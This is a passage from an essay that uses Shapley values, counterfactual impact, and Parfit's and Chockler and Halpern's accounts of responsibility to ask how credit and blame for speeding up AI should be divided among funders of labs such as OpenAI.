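Sempere argues that donors who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together than they otherwise would. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob fund the expensive project together, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needed both donations. If they fund one cheap project each, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but the world gets 20 units instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so in this example maximising Shapley value leads to the better choice.

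He also gives an AI example in which ten people each publish a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and the first copy does all the damage, worth 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have published the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns each of them a million units, so the fact that others would have done the same reduces a person's share of the blame but doesn't eliminate it.

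In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim makes a related complaint about how effective altruists treat other donors. A donor who counts only what would not have happened otherwise has reason to exploit other people's money, by letting them pay for whatever they would pay for anyway and claiming the rest. He cites GiveWell's worry that large health funders might give less because of its donations. He would rather donors cooperated to do as much good as possible together.

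His main example is three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If every team decided that 12.5% was too little to justify the cost, nobody would make a vaccine. The Shapley value divides the full 87.5% equally, giving each team about 29.2%.

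One commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will try. If the others might pull out, the chance that the team is needed goes up, and a sensible team would take that into account. Teams with the same goal could also agree among themselves who should go ahead.

With grants that may accelerate AI, the danger is that too many funders give. Suppose A, B and C would all prefer AI to arrive later, but each expects the other two to fund the lab anyway and thinks joining them would bring some influence. Each correctly expects to cause no acceleration, so all three give, and together they bring AI forward by six months. If only one refused, the other two grants would still be enough, so preventing the acceleration would require two funders to agree to refuse.

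### Decisions should still follow counterfactuals

The usual objection to shares is that they guide future decisions poorly. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the expensive project and can't get it back. Alice can now complete that project and produce 15 units, or fund a cheap project and produce 10. If she compared her original shares, 7.5 for the expensive project and 10 for the cheap one, she would choose the cheap one, which now produces less.

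The discussion of Manheim's post produced another example. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team's attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 2 |
| Two | 75% | 2 |
| Three | 87.5% | 1 |

With all three teams as players, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit after costs. If every team with a positive Shapley value goes ahead, all three do, which is the worst result in the table. A team that knew the other two were trying would stay out, because it would add only one unit of expected value at a cost of two.

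One reply, which Manheim quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is to count as players only the people whose decisions are still "live". Bob's payment is then treated as fixed, so Alice is the only player and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15. Manheim accepted this but thought large donors are rarely the last to decide, because other donors watch what they do and adjust the following year.

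Another commenter pointed out that donors who maximise their own Shapley value might do redundant work just for the credit. Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for choosing what to fund. He still thought telling people to improve their counterfactual estimates didn't address the problem, since it doesn't explain how they should cooperate.

This objection matters less when the aim is to divide responsibility for something that has already happened. Whether Open Philanthropy should have made the 2017 grant depends on what it could have expected to happen with and without the grant, not on its share of responsibility for OpenAI. Shares are useful when several funders have to divide responsibility for a result without counting any of it twice.

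### Who counts as a player

Shapley values depend on how one counts the funders. In the case where a lab needs A and either B or C, suppose that A is really two organisations, one that chooses grants and one that pays for them, as Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did in 2017. If the lab needs both, there are four players. Each half of A gets 2.5 months, and B and C get half a month each. A's combined share has risen from four months to five, and the blame assigned to B and C has halved, although nobody has done anything differently.

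Sempere found the same effect in an invented example about vaccination in India. A charity sends reminders that get another 500,000 people vaccinated at clinics the government built. If the government counts as one player, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

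Credit and blame are harder to divide when some potential donors gave nothing. Suppose A gives a lab money that brings AI forward by six months, and B would have given the same sum if A hadn't.

| How to treat B | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the background, ready to step in | 0 | Not a player |
| As a player | 3 months | 3 months |
| As if B didn't exist | 6 months | Not a player |

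Treating B as background gives the ordinary counterfactual answer, in which B fully replaces A's funding. Treating B as a player gives B half the responsibility, which seems unfair because B never paid anything. Ignoring B makes A responsible for months of acceleration that would have happened anyway. People who disagree about the OpenAI grant often disagree about how to treat other potential donors, because they have different views of how ready those donors were.

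A defender of Shapley values can reply that every rule has some defect like this. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, outlines an impossibility theorem analogous to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranked voting system can meet several reasonable conditions at once. Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms, and its results change when players split or merge, so any rule whose results never changed in this way would violate at least one of the axioms.

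The best one can do is settle the list of players before calculating anything, then check how much the result changes under another reasonable list. FTX and Alameda, for example, had the same owner and bought their Anthropic shares together, so there is a good case for treating them as one funder. Microsoft and Good Ventures made separate decisions for different reasons and should count as two.

### What every coalition would have done

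The Shapley value also requires far more information than a single counterfactual. The calculation takes seven numbers for three funders and 1,023 for ten. The seven are what each funder would have achieved alone, what each pair would have achieved, and what all three achieved compared with no funders. None of them is on record, because even the six-month total depends on what would have happened without any of the funders.

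The donations to OpenAI show how much can depend on these numbers. Musk gave about $38 million, Good Ventures $30 million and all other donors $69 million. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had to raise some minimum sum to last until its investors arrived, and that the other donors count as one player.

| Minimum OpenAI needed | Who could have supplied it | Good Ventures' share | Musk's share | Other donors' share |
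|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | The other donors with either Musk or Good Ventures | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| $100 million | The other donors with Musk | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| $110 million | Only all three together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

As the assumed minimum rises by $20 million, the 2017 grant's share of the responsibility goes from a sixth to zero and then to a third. Its share is zero at $100 million because Good Ventures and the other donors together come to only $99 million. Nobody knows what the real minimum was, or whether there was one. Wazzan's figure of 50 to 75% for Musk wasn't based on any estimate of it.

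Someone who thinks the three minimums are equally likely can average over this uncertainty and give Good Ventures a sixth, Musk a third and the other donors a half. Averages of Shapley values always add up to 100%, which is an advantage over averaging counterfactual impacts. Sempere notes that with many players, a computer can estimate the values from a sample of coalitions instead of working through all of them. That reduces the arithmetic, but someone still has to say what each sampled coalition would have done.

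### Parfit on shares and groups

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to divide a total benefit among the people who produced it. In one of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people are ready to do this, and you can either join them or save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. You should save the ten, because the four can rescue the miners without you. But if five rescuers split the hundred lives equally, your share would be 20, so joining would seem better even though ten more people would die.

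Shares can also understate a person's contribution. Suppose rescuing the hundred miners takes four people and only you and three others are available, but you could save 50 lives elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so it seems you should leave, but then 50 more people die than if you had stayed. Parfit concludes that each person should ask how many more people would be saved if they acted one way rather than another. By that standard, each of the four saves all hundred miners, because the rescue would fail without any one of them.

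In *Shapley values II*, Sempere tests the Shapley value against Parfit's rescue cases. It can favor the right choice in both if each coalition's value is the most lives its members could save, including those you could save elsewhere. When the rescue can succeed without you, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you leave and 26 if you stay. When it can't, your value is 62.5 if you stay and 50 if you leave.

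However, you could reach the same answers by comparing the totals alone, as Parfit recommends. Only the total differs between staying and leaving, and each player gets an equal part of any change in it, so your share rises whenever the total does. If five players together save ten more lives, for example, your share rises by two.

#### What people do together

Comparing one person's options isn't always enough, and Parfit calls it a second mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither of them changed whether he died. Parfit thinks both acted wrongly because they killed him together. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is part of a set of acts that harms someone. If acceleration is harmful, the same principle applies to funders who caused it together, even if it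 would still have happened had any one of them not given.

Assigning credit or blame to a group requires a way to say who belongs to it. Parfit considers two gunmen who shoot a man at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. The man would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire a killer. Parfit therefore defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This definition picks out the two gunmen. But when any two of three funders are enough to cause the acceleration, it picks out three different groups, because any pair could have prevented the acceleration by refusing. Parfit saw the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs four, and he later approached such cases by asking what each person knew.

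The definition does worse when a lab needs funding from A and from either B or C. A is the smallest group that could have prevented the acceleration, so B and C get no blame, even though the lab also needed one of them. The Shapley value assigns B and C one month of the acceleration each, which seems closer to the truth.

Another of Parfit's cases fits the philosophers' and funders' dispute about replacement well. One man tricks you into drinking a poison that will kill you painfully within minutes. A second man can save somebody else's life by doing something that kills you at once, without pain. He does it because he knows you are already dying. Parfit thinks the second man acts rightly and doesn't belong to a group that harms you, since he would not have killed you if the first man hadn't poisoned you.

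A philanthropist who says that a lab would have raised the money anyway, and that joining it was a chance to make it safer, is claiming to be like the second man. Tallinn's aim of displacing "money that doesn't care" is an example. The comparison holds only if other funders would have given the money, and if the philanthropist would have stayed out if they wouldn't have. Open Philanthropy's reasons in 2017 fit the comparison only partly, because it also expected the money to do some good in itself, which is a reason to give whether or not anyone else does.

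Asking what a group did together can show that several funders jointly brought AI forward by six months, but not how much of that each funder should be held responsible for. Sometimes nobody has to divide the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the whole $100 from one child if the other can't pay. The total loss is still $100, and any dispute over how to split it is between the children.

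### Claiming the safety work and accepting the acceleration

Funders of AI labs often cite the labs' safety research. Under both the Shapley value and Parfit's argument, a funder who claims credit for a share of that research must use the same method to work out its share of the acceleration. A funder who claims a fifth of the research may be responsible for more or less than a fifth of the acceleration, because it may have been much harder to replace for one purpose than for the other.

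Suppose a lab publishes 50 safety papers and makes AI arrive ten months sooner, and one funder supplied 22% of its money. Other donors would have replaced all of that money, but the funder also used its board seat to get the lab to write five papers it would otherwise have skipped.

| Method | Safety papers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money for both | 11 | 2.2 months |
| Counterfactual impact for both | 5 | None |
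| Share of the money for papers, counterfactual impact for speed | 11 | None |

A funder can defend either of the first two rows but not the last, because if other donors would have kept the lab running, they would also have paid for most of the papers. A critic who counts 2.2 months of acceleration but only five papers makes the same mistake in reverse.

When the same work does both good and harm, the fact that someone else would soon have done it reduces the credit as well as the blame. If Christiano's research on human feedback made models safer and also helped to sell them, but Schulman's team would soon have developed something just as good, then Christiano deserves less credit for the safety and less blame for speeding up AI.

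Moral credit and blame may be less symmetrical than credit and blame measured in months of acceleration. Parfit says that someone who knows a group of helpers is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. But he plainly doesn't excuse a gunman who knew another gunman was about to fire, so on his view, knowing that a group is already doing enough to cause a harm doesn't remove the moral reason to stay out. A funder who knew that a lab had all the money it needed might therefore deserve little credit for the lab's good work and still share the blame for any harm it did.

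What the funder knew also matters in Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose a donor in 2017 had seen a 20% chance that the lab would depend on its grant, a 50% chance that one other donor could do the same job, and a 30% chance that the grant would make no contribution to speed at all. Its degree of blame would be

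0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.45

The definition deliberately leaves out the donor's intentions and alternatives. Both probably matter a good deal here, since the early philanthropists wanted a safer lab and the acceleration was a side effect.

### Later investors' free choices

A defender of OpenAI's early donors could say that responsibility passed to Microsoft when it freely chose to invest in 2019. The same reasoning sometimes appears in law. Chockler and Halpern take an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest and, just as the fire is dying, another deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré think only the second person caused the forest to burn.

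Chockler and Halpern think that whether the first person is a cause of the forest fire depends on what the second person would have done without the cigarette. If the second person would have started a fire anyway, the first isn't a cause. If he acted only because he saw the flames, both people are causes. Chockler and Halpern give the first person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in that case, but their formula gives 1, because there would have been no forest fire without the cigarette.

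Parfit says it is irrelevant that other people's acts also helped cause a result. On his view, an early donor is responsible for whatever would not have happened without the donation, no matter how many people made free choices in between.

Suppose OpenAI needed both an early donor and Microsoft to bring AI forward by 12 months, and Microsoft would have achieved nothing with any other lab. The donor and Microsoft then each have a counterfactual impact of 12 months and a Shapley value of six months. Suppose instead that Microsoft would otherwise have backed another lab and brought AI forward by eight months. The donor's counterfactual impact falls to four months and its Shapley value to two, while Microsoft's Shapley value rises to ten. Microsoft chooses freely in both cases, so the donor's share is smaller only because Microsoft could have brought AI forward through another lab.

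A later investor's freedom to choose whether to invest does affect what a donor could expect in advance. If the donor in 2017 had seen a one in four chance that a company like Microsoft would invest, and no other lab for that company to back, the expected acceleration would have been three months. After Microsoft invested, it was 12 months.
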